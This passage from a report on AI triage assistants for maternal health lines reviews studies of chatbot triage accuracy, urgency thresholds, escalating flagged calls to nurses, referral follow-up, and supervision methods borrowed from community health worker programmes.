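Bean and colleagues also repeated the experiment with a language model playing the patient. The chatbots did better with these simulated patients than with people, and the simulated results only weakly predicted how people had done. An operator that tests its follow-up questions on simulated callers will probably overestimate how well they work. Scripted answers are reasonable for comparing versions of the assistant, but the final test needs women like the callers.

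### Tests of consumer chatbots

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer service for health questions. For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues gave it 60 written cases, each in 16 versions, and reported that it rated 51.6% of emergencies (33 of 64 responses) as less urgent than they were. All 33 errors came from two scenarios, with 28 from a worsening asthma attack and five from diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. In another 128 responses about strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and a torn aorta, the chatbot missed no emergencies. It also recommended seeing a doctor to 64.8% of the patients who could safely have stayed at home.

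OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect how people typically use the service, according to the medical magazine Pulse. This criticism has some merit, because the prompts told the chatbot to choose one of four letters even if it would normally ask a question. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six other recent models on the same emergencies. The models underestimated the urgency in 17% of responses to the original prompts. When the patient's message read more naturally, the figure was 50% if the models answered in their own words and 21% if they had to choose a letter. All the free-text answers counted as failures still told the patient to see a doctor soon, usually the same day. A doctor who reviewed some of these answers also disputed that the asthma case needed an emergency department.

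The 51.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies. The contrast between obvious and developing emergencies is more useful. Fits and heavy bleeding are as obvious as a stroke. The woman with a headache and swollen feet is more like the asthma patient who could still speak in full sentences. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) also reports that ChatGPT Health often identified the dangerous finding in its explanation but still reassured the patient. A grader that checked only for a mention of the danger would pass such answers.

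Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that 60% of free-text answers made the urgency depend on information the model had not been given, such as a blood sugar reading. This is sensible for a patient with a meter, but a caller can only check what she can see or feel. In borderline cases, ChatGPT Health's recommendation shifted in 32 of 240 responses when the message included a remark such as one from a friend or relative playing down the symptoms, compared with 8 of 240 without one. Many callers will repeat what a mother-in-law has said about the pregnancy, so the test should include such calls.

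The caller's language can change the advice as well. Wong (2026), in *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, described a persistent headache, blurred vision and nausea to Gemini 3.5 Flash in six languages, 30 times in each. The model recommended an emergency room in 30% of the English runs and none of the Hindi runs, although it rated the symptoms about equally severe. Adding a sentence that placed the patient in the United States raised the rate by up to 76.7 percentage points in the other languages. The model seems to infer the country from the language and adjust its advice to match. An operator should tell the model where its callers live and what care they can reach, then test it with the same emergencies in every language it serves.

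*Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 3,153 real messages about mothers and newborns in English, Nepali and five Indian languages. The four best models recognised only about two-thirds of emergencies. They also raised false alarms on 7.4% of routine messages typed in Latin letters, compared with 3.8% of those in the language's own script. Converting the Latin letters into that script removed most of the gap in overall accuracy. Script matters for spoken services too, because speech software has to transcribe callers in one script or the other, and some of it writes Urdu in Latin letters. An operator can therefore choose the script that its model handles better. Newer models may have narrowed the gap, but these figures do not show how well models perform in Hausa or Kinyarwanda, which need their own tests.

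Asking the model how confident it is does not seem to identify the uncertain calls that the assistant could pass on. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots missed 23 emergencies and gave a high confidence rating every time. They gave the same rating in 95.6% of all responses, so it carried almost no information.

### Where to set the threshold

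One reason to escalate readily is that a woman who bleeds heavily after birth can die within hours, which is far worse than a wasted journey. People also tend to wait too long when they decide for themselves. Participants in the British experiment underestimated how urgent their scenarios were, with or without a chatbot. In the 2% example, the assistant sends about seven women for care needlessly for each urgent case it catches. This is justified if missing one urgent case does more harm than seven needless journeys.

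That average does not show how many false alarms come with each extra case caught. If the operator lowers its cut-offs so that recall rises to 95% and the false alarm rate rises to 25%, the assistant catches 13 more urgent cases but raises 1,143 more false alarms, or 88 for each extra case. Some operators would still accept this for a haemorrhage, but few would for a fever that could safely wait until morning.

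A needless journey may cost a day's wages and the hire of a car, and it lengthens the queue in front of a woman who is bleeding. Jha and colleagues and Jagga and colleagues both list anxiety and extra demand on health services among the harms of false alarms, though neither team measured them. Lost trust could be worse, because women who stop believing the warnings may stay at home in a real emergency. If needless journeys reduced the share of warned women who go for care from 90% to 77%, about 23 more of the 177 women whose urgent cases the assistant caught would stay at home, which is as many as it missed.

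Much of this dispute comes from trying to apply one threshold to every symptom. For heavy bleeding or fits, the assistant should always send the woman for care at once, because no plausible number of wasted journeys outweighs a missed case. For a headache or a fever in pregnancy, it should first ask questions that separate dangerous cases from the rest. If her answers leave doubt, it can send her to the nearest clinic the same day, which is less of a burden than a night journey to hospital and causes little delay.

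Specialists will still disagree about particular signs. When a baby moves less than usual late in pregnancy, MATRI's rules require same-day care, while Noora's classify it as an emergency. This is partly because Noora's system has only two levels of urgency, but an operator still has to give the caller one answer. The health ministry should settle this, as it should other conflicts in the guidance, rather than leave the choice to whoever sets the cut-offs.

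Operators that don't decide how to balance missed emergencies against needless trips to the doctor may set that balance by accident when they choose a model. In *CARE-Bench*, with the short instruction, GPT-5.5 missed 9.8% of urgent cases but recommended a doctor in 56.9% of the cases that did not yet call for one. Gemini Pro missed 37.3% of urgent cases and recommended a doctor in 14.6% of the cases that did not yet need one. An operator that replaced GPT-5.5 with Gemini Pro would therefore cut needless trips but miss almost four times as many emergencies, even if it kept all its rules the same.

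## Handing urgent calls to a person who can act

When the assistant flags the woman with the headache and swollen feet as urgent, she is still at home, using a neighbour's phone. Someone has to see the flag, speak to her and get her to a hospital that can treat high blood pressure. Health researchers often group the problems that follow a danger sign into three delays: in deciding to seek care, in reaching it, and in getting proper treatment after arriving. *Towards sustainable emergence transportation system for maternal and new born* (Njiro, Ngowi and colleagues, 2023) describes these delays in a study of an emergency transport programme in Tanzania. A health line adds its own steps, and a failure at any of them can keep a woman from getting care.

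| Step | What to measure | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | Share of urgent calls that the assistant flags | The assistant treats the call as routine |
| Queue | Number of flags waiting, and the longest wait | False alarms sit in front of real emergencies |
| Pick-up | Minutes until a nurse opens the case | Every nurse is busy or off duty |
| Reaching the woman | Share of flagged women who speak to a nurse within the target time | The phone is off, or back with its owner |
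| Decision to go | Share who say they will go, and when | Her family refuses, or she fears the cost |
| Transport | Minutes from decision to departure | No vehicle, fuel or money |
| Arrival | Share who reach a facility, and how long it takes | She turns back, or goes to the wrong place |
| Treatment | Share who get the treatment they need | No drugs or no trained staff |
| Confirmation | Share of flags whose outcome the operator knows | Nobody asks |

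Small losses at each step add up. If one in ten of the women who reached each of the eight steps up to treatment got no further, only 43% of urgent callers would be treated. An operator that measured only how fast its nurses picked up would not notice these losses.

### How PROMPTS passes on urgent messages

PROMPTS, a free text-message service that works on basic phones, grew out of appointment reminders that the nonprofit Jacaranda Health sent to pregnant women in Kenya, who began to text back with questions. Vatsa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women*, tested it in a trial that began in late 2021 across 40 health facilities. At the time, software assigned each message a topic and a priority, and sent automated guidance in response to about 86% of messages. Trained agents handled the rest, and replied to high-priority messages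 within a minute.

The one-minute figure comes from the description of the service, not from the trial's results, and it is the time to a reply, which may not be a conversation. According to Jacaranda Health's *Helpdesk Stories*, agents can talk to the woman within an hour. An operator should measure both the time to a reply and the time to a conversation, because sending a text that tells her to go to hospital doesn't establish whether she can get there.

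PROMPTS now receives 15,000 questions a day, according to NPR's *Can an AI chatbot save lives by answering texts about pregnancy?* (2026). The software flags about 7% of messages as potentially urgent and sends them to a special queue that bypasses the automated replies. A nurse can then read the woman's earlier questions and call her. Eighteen nurses answer questions, monitor the service and audit its replies around the clock.

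A nurse on a voice line would have less reliable information than a PROMPTS nurse, who reads what the woman typed. A transcript may be wrong, so the nurse should ask about the symptoms again. But the caller is still on the line when the assistant flags her, so it can transfer her directly, and the nurse doesn't have to find her again on a phone that may have gone back to a neighbour. Callers should also be able to press a key for a nurse at any time, in case the assistant has wrongly treated their question as routine. Jacaranda is piloting voice features for women with low literacy, according to MIT Solve's *PROMPTS*.

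### Six minutes per case

The published figures give a rough idea of how much time each PROMPTS nurse has:

- 15,000 questions × 7% = 1,050 urgent messages a day, or about 44 an hour
- 18 nurses × 40 hours ÷ 168 hours in a week = about 4.3 nurses on duty
- 4.3 × 60 minutes ÷ 44 messages = about 6 minutes per message

The calculation assumes that nurses work a 40-hour week with no leave, breaks or other tasks, that messages arrive evenly day and night, and that each needs one nurse's attention only once. Most of these assumptions overstate the time available for each message, since nurses also audit replies, for example. But several messages may come from one woman, which would leave more time for each case.

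In those six minutes, the nurse has to read the history, call the woman, ask about her symptoms, persuade her to go to a hospital, find one and record what happened. Six minutes may be enough if the woman lives near a hospital and her husband is willing. If the average case took ten minutes, Jacaranda would need at least 31 nurses for urgent messages alone.

Women may wait a long time even when nurses can keep up on average. Suppose each case takes five minutes on average, but messages arrive at random and some cases take much longer than others. By a standard formula for call centres, the average wait would be about 11 minutes with four nurses and under two minutes with five. Operators should therefore base staffing on the wait at the busiest hour, and nurses should take cases of bleeding and fits first.

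More false alarms would lengthen the queue. Doubling the false alarm rate would do more harm if more of the 1,050 flags were already false. The first row below uses the share of flags that Noora Health's nurses marked as false, and the last row uses the earlier example in which 2% of calls are urgent.

| False alarms among flags now | Flags a day after false alarms double | Minutes per flag |
|---|---|---|
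| 18% | 1,239 | 5.0 |
| 50% | 1,575 | 3.9 |
| 88% | 1,974 | 3.1 |

The assistant would flag as many real emergencies as before, but each would wait longer. In the last two rows, nurses who needed five minutes per case would fall further behind every hour.

An earlier account, the Rockefeller Foundation's *AI Meets Motherhood to Bridge the Information Gap in Africa*, describes a heavier load. PROMPTS then received 10,000 to 12,000 questions a day and passed 30% of them to about a dozen nurses. By the same calculation, they had just over a minute for each question. That 30% included complex questions that were not urgent, some of which a nurse can answer by typing a line or two. If the 18 nurses still answer these non-urgent questions, they have less than six minutes for each urgent one.

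### Services that put a health worker in between

In Ethiopia's HEP Assist, health extension workers, the country's CHWs, ring a call centre about difficult cases. Nurses and midwives answer, consult an AI tool limited to Ministry of Health guidelines and talk the worker through the decision. The AI does not speak to patients, and mostly does not speak to the callers either. It names the guideline and page behind each answer so that the nurses and midwives can check it, according to Dimagi's *40,000 Health Workers, One AI-Powered Lifeline*, a podcast interview with two of the people behind the service.

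This arrangement has two safeguards that a mother lacks when she calls an AI assistant herself. A clinician can reject the AI's answer before anyone hears it, and the health worker can examine the patient. But it needs enough people to answer the phone. The service is meant for all 40,000 health extension workers, and about 650 had used it by March 2026, according to Last Mile Health's *AI in service of community health* (2026). The six-month pilot had 20 agents, according to *IDinsight*, a project profile from data.org. Workers have made about 18,000 calls, but only 6,555 became AI-supported consultations. Abraham Zerihun, who directs Last Mile Health's work in Ethiopia, told Dimagi that some calls go unanswered or are rejected because agents are busy.

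Last Mile Health's next step is to give the tool directly to health workers. This would remove the queue, but also the clinician who checks the answers, so it makes more sense for routine questions than for emergencies.

Last Mile Health reports a "resolution rate" of 90%, meaning that the worker got the guidance she asked for. According to Zerihun, workers treated 53% of cases in the community and referred 37%, which also adds up to 90%. A case therefore seems to count as "resolved" when the worker sends the patient to hospital, even if the patient never arrives.

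*Teleconsultation Support for Obstetric Emergencies During the COVID-19 Pandemic in Rural Nepal* (Maharjan, Rajbhandari and colleagues, 2025) describes a helpline that used volunteer clinicians and no AI. Health workers at 551 rural facilities each got the phone numbers of three to five of the 33 volunteers. The callers were mostly auxiliary nurse-midwives, who had 18 months of training and were allowed to manage only normal births. They logged 429 consultations in a year, although the clinicians said they had received many more. Of the logged cases, 72.5% ended in referral, and the health workers managed 21% on site.

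Volunteers could not answer while driving or performing surgery, and they did not feel obliged to ring back. Some health workers then stopped calling. An operator that relies on local doctors should therefore pay them for set shifts and pass the call to a second person if the first does not answer within about a minute.

Malawi's toll-free hotline, whose name means "Health Centre by Phone", is closer to what a voice-only caller needs. *SMS versus voice messaging to deliver MNCH communication in rural Malawi* explains that the hotline's staff trained with parts of the government's community health worker course and that software prompts them as they advise and refer callers. Staff like these could help with the shortage of nurses. If a woman is bleeding heavily, no further judgement is needed to send her to hospital, so someone with less training than a nurse can start arranging transport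 while the nurses take calls about headaches and fevers that may or may not be urgent.

### What the local health worker can do

A community health worker (CHW) can walk to the house when nobody answers the phone. She may also know which neighbour has a motorbike and which relative will object. But she may be away or asleep, and she cannot treat pre-eclampsia.

Referrals to CHWs also get lost. In a South African project that referred women for counselling, some returned to the clinic weeks later without having heard from anyone. *Implementation outcomes of a health systems strengthening intervention for perinatal women* attributes this to illegible forms, wrong phone numbers, and staff being slow to send or forward emails. The same failures would be far more dangerous in an emergency.

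A Kenyan pilot sent each referral from its hotline doctors by text instead of on paper, to both the community health worker and her supervisor. *Leveraging telemedicine to improve MNCH uptake in Kenya* (Anab, Gitau and colleagues, 2026) reports that mothers in the pilot areas had about five postnatal visits in the first six weeks, compared with four elsewhere. The researchers did not assign areas at random, and more visits do not prove that the service handled emergencies well. Still, a health line could easily adopt the practice of texting both people.

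For an urgent call, the operator should alert the community health worker (CHW) as well as the nurse. The message should say where the woman is and that she needs to go to hospital now, so that the CHW doesn't spend time reconsidering the decision. It should also ask for a reply. If none comes within ten minutes, the nurse should contact the supervisor.

### From the decision to the right hospital

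The nurse should ask how the woman will travel, who will go with her, who will look after her other children and whether she has the money, because "Will you go?" is too easy to answer with a yes. If someone else decides whether she goes, the nurse should offer to speak to that person. Health workers in Nepal found it easier to persuade families when they could say that an expert had advised referral.

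A family persuaded to go to hospital may still be unable to pay for transport. Transport to a referral hospital in Nepal cost about $50 on average. *Can she make it?* includes a health volunteer's account of a woman in northern Ghana with a complicated pregnancy who died at home because her family could not afford the 40-kilometre journey. Even a hospital with an ambulance may be unable to send it. *Understanding barriers to implementing referral procedures* describes Tanzanian patients who had to buy the fuel themselves.

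A dispatch service in Tanzania handles transport more completely than a health line could by itself. *Leveraging digital health and ambulatory and taxi services* (Nkaka, Ogendo and Kafwimi, 2023) describes how dispatchers use an app to judge the emergency and choose the hospital, then send a government ambulance or a local driver. The system pays the driver by phone once the patient arrives, and dispatchers follow up to learn the outcome. The service has transported more than 10,000 mothers and newborns. Where no such service exists, the operator needs its own list of drivers in each district, with agreed fares and a fund to pay them.

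The nearest clinic is often the wrong place to send an urgent caller. *A Sierra Leone 2021 Midwifery Clinical Training Needs Assessment* reports that women who reached a community health centre often needed a second referral to a hospital. Maharjan and colleagues cite a survey in which only 6% of Nepali facilities that offered vaginal births had all eight essential medicines for mothers. One of the helpline's experts said that some life-saving drugs cost only 15 cents, but the facility did not have them.

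Nurses therefore need a list of which emergencies each facility can treat, at what hours, and whom to ring there. They should ring before the woman sets out, because the list may be out of date and the surgeon may be away that night. In Nepal, clinicians at district hospitals who knew they couldn't treat a case sent the woman straight to a larger hospital, which saved her a stop.

If the right hospital is hours away, a closer clinic may be able to stop the bleeding or inject magnesium sulphate for fits while the nurse arranges the rest of the journey. She has to confirm that the clinic has the drug and someone willing to give it. One Nepali expert recommended the injection to nursing staff who did not feel confident enough to give it.

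Warning the hospital also gives it time to prepare. Referred patients were arriving at a health centre in Serere, Uganda, without notice and in uncoordinated ambulances, and mothers had not had the right treatment before they left. *Improving referral outcomes in Eastern Uganda through a social media digital platform* (Owolabi, Nelson and colleagues, 2024) reports that these problems contributed to eight avoidable deaths of mothers and babies in seven months. In response, the district set up a WhatsApp group that included midwives, laboratory staff and the operating theatre team.

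### Nights, dropped calls and borrowed phones

In Nepal, 39% of consultations took place between 8 pm and 8 am. If PROMPTS had the same pattern, about 34 urgent messages would arrive each hour of the night, and two nurses on duty would each have about three and a half minutes per message.

*Faith's Story*, from Jacaranda Health, describes how automation can take over some of this work. Faith Asayo was nine weeks pregnant when she began to bleed heavily. Her husband texted PROMPTS at 9 p.m. Within minutes, an automated reply identified bleeding as a warning sign, advised her to go to hospital and offered an ambulance. Replying "yes" sent her details to Rescue.co, a private ambulance service, which reached her about 20 minutes later. She lost the pregnancy but received prompt treatment, and a helpdesk agent rang the next morning to offer counselling.

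This is one case, chosen by the organisation that runs the service, in a county where almost every woman lives within an hour of a hospital. The order of events is still worth copying, because the first reply contained both the instruction and the offer of transport, and neither had to wait for a nurse. A voice assistant could play a recorded instruction and ask the caller to press 1 for an ambulance. It should make that offer only where an ambulance will come at that hour. Otherwise, it should tell her to wake someone who can take her to a hospital, and put her through to a nurse.

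A call may drop before the transfer, so the assistant should begin with "Go to the hospital now. Do not wait for us to call you." It should then ask the caller which village she is in and whether the nurse can reach her on this number. If the line drops, the system should ring back at once and keep the case open until a person has spoken to her. After two or three failed attempts, the nurse should send the community health worker.

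WelTel, a text service for Kenyan women with HIV, shows how to follow up with people who do not reply. According to *The use, adherence, and evaluation of interactive text-messaging*, clinic staff received a weekly list of women who had not answered a routine message and rang them to ask why. Staff had 48 hours to ring a woman who reported a problem, which is far too slow for bleeding, but a health line could follow up an unanswered call within minutes.

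The phone may also belong to someone else. *A Short Message Service (SMS) increases postpartum care-seeking behavior* reports that a small share of women in PROMPTS's follow-up surveys had enrolled with a partner's or neighbour's phone. In Malawi, some women registered with relatives' or community volunteers' phones, according to *The role of the community of purpose in maternal mHealth interventions*.

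Faith's husband sent the message himself, but another woman may have called without her husband's knowledge, perhaps about an injury he caused. When a man answers, the nurse should ask for the woman and say nothing about her question. During the first call, the assistant can ask the woman whom the nurse may speak to if she is unavailable. If the woman's life may be in danger and nobody can bring her to the phone, the nurse may have to tell whoever answers that the woman needs to go to hospital now. The nurse can do this without revealing what the woman asked. The operator should write this rule with local clinicians and women's groups before launch, so that a nurse with six minutes does not have to invent it.

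### Finding out whether she arrived

The share of patients who complete a referral ranges from almost none to nearly all across studies. *Low referral completion of rapid diagnostic test-negative patients* reports that volunteers testing for malaria in Sierra Leone referred 417 pregnant women, of whom three arrived. In five countries, staff referred 2,233 women after a pregnancy scan, and 71% went. Among those interviewed for *Factors influencing referrals for ultrasound-diagnosed complications during prenatal care*, more than 90% went in Kenya, Zambia and the Democratic Republic of Congo, but just over half did in Guatemala and Pakistan.

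Much of the variation seems to depend on how ill the patient is. Almost all the Sierra Leone referrals were for fever after a negative malaria test. *Community Health Workers and Stand-Alone or Integrated Case Management of Malaria* describes a study in the same country in which about 90% of patients with severe malaria completed their referral, compared with 1% of those who had tested negative. For newborns, *A systematic review of community-to-facility neonatal referral completion rates* found completion rates from 34% to over 90%. One Nepali trial referred about 60% of its newborns, mostly for skin or cord problems, and only 48% of those families went.

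A low completion rate may partly reflect families' sensible judgement that a false alarm was not serious. But a woman with pre-eclampsia could die if her family makes the same judgement, because a headache and swollen feet do not feel like an emergency. Operators should report completion rates separately for each danger sign, since a high rate for heavy bleeding could hide a low rate for headaches.

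In Uganda, 54% of children whom community health workers referred did not complete the referral. *Estimating the cost of referral and willingness to pay for referral* found that the odds of completing it were nearly three times as high for children with danger signs, but about a quarter as high for children who had received some treatment first. Parents may have thought that the first treatment was enough. By the same logic, an assistant that tells a woman to go to hospital should not add advice about rest and water, which could give her a reason to wait.

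The result also depends on whom the operator counts. *Assessment of the uptake of neonatal and young infant referrals* covers 148 mothers with young babies whom community health workers referred in a South African settlement. Of the 110 mothers interviewed, 104 (95%) had completed the referral. Ten others said nobody had ever referred them, and counting them as failures lowers the rate to 87%. If none of the 38 mothers who were not interviewed went, the rate was 70%. Callers on borrowed phones will be even harder to find, so an operator should publish both the lowest and highest rates calculated in this way.

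The operator has to ask the woman whether she received treatment, and ask the hospital too if she agrees, because hospital records can't be relied on to show this. *Characterizing the referral care continuum among complex obstetric patients*, a study in Malawi, could calculate how long the referral took for only 239 of 398 women. In two cases described by the Rockefeller Foundation, one of bleeding and one of a baby that had stopped moving, PROMPTS nurses called the women to make sure they had received treatment.

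A three-minute call about each of PROMPTS's 1,050 daily flags would take about nine more full-time nurses, though staff without clinical training could make most of these calls. The expense is hard to avoid because a fast reply does not guarantee that a woman will seek care. In its trial, PROMPTS had no significant effect on whether women sought care for danger signs. The person who calls should ask whether the woman went to a clinic or hospital, when she arrived, what the staff did and whether they sent her elsewhere. For heavy bleeding or fits, that person should call within an hour or two and, if the woman is still at home, pass the call straight back to a nurse.

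## Supervising the assistant as community health workers are supervised

The nurses behind a health line handle only the calls that the assistant flags or that callers ask to transfer. Someone else has to oversee the rest, including those where the assistant mistook an emergency for a routine question. Health systems have long had this problem with community health workers (CHWs), who advise families that cannot judge the advice, often far from any clinician. An operator can borrow the health systems' supervision methods, though some work less well than their wide use suggests.

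An assistant is easier to supervise than a CHW in some ways. The operator can record every call and correct an answer for all callers at once, whereas a CHW's supervisor sees only a few of her visits, and correcting a mistake across a workforce means retraining thousands of people. But a CHW's mistaken belief affects only the families she serves (about a thousand people for an ASHA in India), while an assistant may repeat its mistake to everyone who asks the same question. If one question in 500 on a service the size of PROMPTS were about a headache late in pregnancy, a wrong answer would reach 30 women a day.

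### Watching, re-examining and reading records

The most direct method is for the supervisor to sit in silently on a consultation and note what the worker asks, examines and advises. In a more thorough version, a second clinician then re-examines the patient to find out what was really wrong. In *Assessing the Quality of Sick Child Care Provided by Community Health Workers*, Miller, Amouzou and colleagues (2015) used this fuller method with 137 health extension workers and 257 sick children in Ethiopia, and worked out what cheaper methods would have missed.

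Re-examining the children showed that the workers had managed 63% of them correctly, whereas watching alone would have put the figure at 76%. Watching alone was worst at detecting failed referrals. Of 61 children who needed referral, the workers failed to refer 29 correctly, and watching alone would have revealed only 4 of those failures. The observers had judged each treatment against the worker's own diagnosis, without recording the child's symptoms, so they saw nothing wrong when a worker overlooked a danger sign and then correctly treated a milder illness.

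Listening to a recorded call is like watching a health worker with a patient, and a reviewer who checks only whether the reply fits the question will miss the same errors. To re-examine a caller, a nurse can ring her back and ask about her symptoms from the beginning, before looking at the assistant's answer. But the nurse can't measure blood pressure over the phone, so she may not be able to tell whether the woman with the headache and swollen feet is in danger.

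An operator could get closer to a true re-examination at an antenatal clinic. Women in the waiting room would ask the assistant their questions, and a midwife would then examine them and correct any wrong advice before they left. These women would differ from callers at home because they had already decided to come to the clinic. Recruitment also affected the Ethiopian sample. Of the children the health workers had called in for the survey, 27% were severely ill, compared with 6% of those the survey team found by going door to door.

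Reading the worker's records is much cheaper, and a supervisor can cover many patients in an afternoon. In Ethiopia, a supervisor reading the registers would have found 9 of the 29 failed referrals, more than an observer would have, because the forms listed symptoms as well as treatments. The forms were unusually detailed and followed the clinical guidelines step by step. But a worker records only what she notices, and the researchers had to assume that the child did not have any symptom left blank.

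An assistant's log includes every patient, but its transcripts may contain errors, such as "five months" when the caller said "nine months". The operator should therefore keep the audio, and reviewers should listen to it whenever the advice depends on a number or on a symptom the caller denied.

### Test cases and pretend patients

Many CHWs see so few sick children that a supervisor could wait all day to observe one visit. In Liberia, supervisors instead acted out three cases with each of 155 CHWs (Downey, McKenna and colleagues, 2021, *Measuring Knowledge of Community Health Workers at the Last Mile in Liberia*). The supervisor played the child's caregiver, and the worker asked questions, carried out tests and decided what to do. The workers recognised the danger sign in 50% of the pneumonia cases and 44% of the diarrhoea cases. In the diarrhoea case, the sign was severe malnutrition, which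 the worker could find only by measuring the child's arm.

Test cases measure what a worker knows, so they may overstate how well she performs on an ordinary day. The error is not always large, though. Downey and colleagues cite a study in Malawi where results from test cases came within nine percentage points of those from observation with re-examination.

The three cases took about two hours per worker, while an assistant can answer thousands of test questions overnight. But coaching works less well on an assistant. A CHW who learns to measure the arm of one thin child will probably measure the next child's too. If an operator corrects an assistant's answer to one test question, the same fault may remain when a caller words the question differently, so the operator needs to retest each correction with many wordings. The Liberian team wrote new cases after its pilot so that workers already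 given feedback would not have an advantage. An operator should likewise keep some questions hidden from the people who adjust the assistant.

Supervisors and researchers also send actors who pretend to be patients. *Comparing the use of direct observation, standardized patients and exit interviews* (Aujla, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 13 studies that compared these methods directly and found none clearly better, partly because each may measure a different aspect of care. Actors are easier to use on a health line than in a clinic, since they don't have to look ill. But an actor who has learned her symptoms will probably describe them more clearly than a frightened caller would.

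### Families, colleagues and performance data

In Pakistan, a supervisor is meant to visit each of her 25 or so community health workers (CHWs) every month and talk to the worker's clients as well. Kenyan supervisors are supposed to join household visits. Both examples come from *Community health workers at the dawn of a new era* (Westgate, Musoke and colleagues, 2021), which compared 29 large CHW programmes. By talking to the family, a supervisor can find out what they understood and whether they acted on it. An assistant's supervisors could do the same by ringing or visiting callers afterwards, though this is difficult when callers have borrowed the phone.

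Villagers also supervise a CHW informally. They know her, compare what she told them and can complain to someone. Six of the 29 programmes make this formal through village committees or similar groups. In a Ugandan trial, communities received data on their health centre's performance and agreed on a plan with its staff, and deaths among children under five fell by 33%. *Supervising community health workers in low-income countries* (Hill, Dumbaugh and colleagues, 2014) classed the trial as the only high-quality study of the 22 reviewed, although the trial concerned health centres and not CHWs.

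Nobody in the village knows the assistant as they would a community health worker, and two women in different districts who receive the same wrong answer will probably never meet. An operator could partly make up for this by playing the assistant's answers to the most common questions for village health committees and asking what would not work there. Committee members would probably notice a reference to a closed clinic but be less likely to notice a missing warning about headaches.

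Group and peer supervision both rely on colleagues. One programme in Guatemala replaced one of two yearly individual visits with a group meeting, and supervisors reached 86% of workers, compared with 60% under the usual system. In Indonesia, health workers with low vaccination rates trained beside a stronger colleague for one or two weeks. Their vaccination coverage rose by 39 points more than a comparison group's, though Hill and colleagues suspect better reporting explains part of the gain.

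A regular meeting between the nurses who take transferred calls and the CHWs who visit callers is probably a better use of this method than the obvious equivalent, a model grader. A colleague is useful partly because she has treated different patients. A CHW may have heard from three families that the assistant told them to give water to a young baby, a pattern that a reviewer who listens to one call at a time could miss.

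Supervisors can also give workers feedback from data. In Mali, a supervisor who showed each CHW a dashboard of her own performance raised the average number of home visits by almost 40 a month. The number of visits does not measure their quality, and an operator that tracks only the number of calls could likewise miss a fall in the quality of answers. A CHW can act on feedback herself, but someone has to change an assistant's documents or instructions. Even for human workers, Deussom, Mwarey and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic review of performance-enhancing health worker supervision approaches*, found that 28 of 57 studies did not specify how anyone used the information from a supervision visit.

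### How much supervision improves care

The largest analysis is *The effectiveness of supervision strategies to improve health care provider practices* (Rowe, Ross-Degnan and colleagues, 2022), which combines 81 studies from 36 low- and middle-income countries. Most of the results below are for professionals such as nurses and are percentages, such as the share of patients who received correct care. In an audit with feedback, someone summarises a worker's performance, often from her records, and gives her the summary.

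| Comparison | Difference in percentage points | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Routine supervision against none | 10.7 higher | Median of nine comparisons |
| Audit with feedback against none | 10.1 higher | Median of six comparisons |
| Supervision added to other measures, such as training | 4.1 higher | Median of four comparisons |
| Supervisor solves problems together with the worker | 14.2 to 20.8 higher | Statistical models |
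| Supervisors are themselves supervised | 8.8 to 11.5 higher | Statistical models |
| Supervisor uses a checklist | 4.1 to 5.8 higher, but could be chance | Statistical models |
| Supervisor has had training | From no change to 14.3 higher, but could be chance | Statistical models |

A gain of 10.7 points would take a clinic from 40% correct care to about 51%, so nearly half its patients would still receive incorrect care. Results varied widely, with a quarter of the nine comparisons at 6.9 points or less and a quarter at 27.9 or more. Rowe and colleagues rate all this evidence as low quality, mainly because many studies had a high risk of bias. Only four studies covered lay workers such as CHWs, and their results differed too much to give a typical effect.

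More frequent visits do not reliably help. In one good trial with lay workers, monthly supervision was 7.5 points better than supervision every two months. But when a family planning programme in Brazil cut its visits from monthly to quarterly, it lost neither clients nor staff. Supervisors there had spent an average of 6 minutes per visit discussing performance and 59 minutes collecting statistics, so the cut removed little discussion of performance. Deussom and colleagues report better productivity and performance in 23 of 31 approaches with monthly visits and in one of four with quarterly visits. Because they included only approaches that had succeeded in some way, these figures cannot show how often either schedule works.

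*Association between supportive supervision and performance of community health workers in India* (Gopalakrishnan, Diamond-Smith and colleagues, 2021) also found a link between more supervision and better performance. Among 809 nutrition workers in two Indian states, the odds of performing well were 70% higher for those who received more intensive supervision. The workers reported their own supervision and performance, and supervision was not randomly assigned. The analysis adjusted for differences between districts and for the workers' earlier performance, but unmeasured differences could still account for some of the gap.

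Checklists have mixed results. Philippine midwives whose supervisors used a checklist improved their scores by 11 points, compared with 5 points under ordinary supervision, but Rowe and colleagues found no clear benefit across many studies. Hill and colleagues warn that long lists tire supervisors, who may then fill them in without thinking. Someone who reviews hundreds of an assistant's answers against 13 criteria could easily do the same.

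The size of these effects does not apply to an assistant, which cannot be encouraged or coached in the same way. The results for problem-solving and for supervising the supervisors are more useful, though they come from exploratory models. They suggest that a reviewer who finds a bad answer should be able to get the faulty passage rewritten, not just record a low score. A senior clinician should also listen again to some of the calls each reviewer has approved.

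*A Landscape Analysis of Supportive Supervisory Mechanisms* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) reviews the guidelines of seven Indian health programmes that rely on community health workers called ASHAs. Two required training for supervisors, one counted how many ASHAs had received a visit, and none explained how to check the quality of supervision.

Westgate and colleagues found weak supervision in 15 of their 29 programmes. In 26 of the 29, the supervisors are clinic or district staff, who often already have a full workload. Some countries have tried full-time supervisors instead. Liberia assigns each one about ten CHWs and expects her to spend 80% of her time in the field. In at least one South African province, the government did not renew such supervisors' contracts, which undermined the programme's early success. An operator that asks local nurses to check its assistant's answers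 in their spare time can expect similar problems, which one Indian team has measured.

### Supervisors behind a chatbot

*ASHABot* (Ramjee, Meena and colleagues, 2024) describes a WhatsApp chatbot for ASHAs that is backed up by the nurse-midwives who supervise them. The team built it with Khushi Baby, a nonprofit in Rajasthan. ASHAs type or speak a question in Hindi, and GPT-4 answers from the official ASHA training modules and other documents. If it finds no answer there, it replies "I don't know" and sends the question to several nurse-midwives, who have 18 months of training. Once at least three have given a relevant reply, a language model identifies the most common answer and sends it to the ASHA. If there is a tie, the system asks more nurse-midwives.

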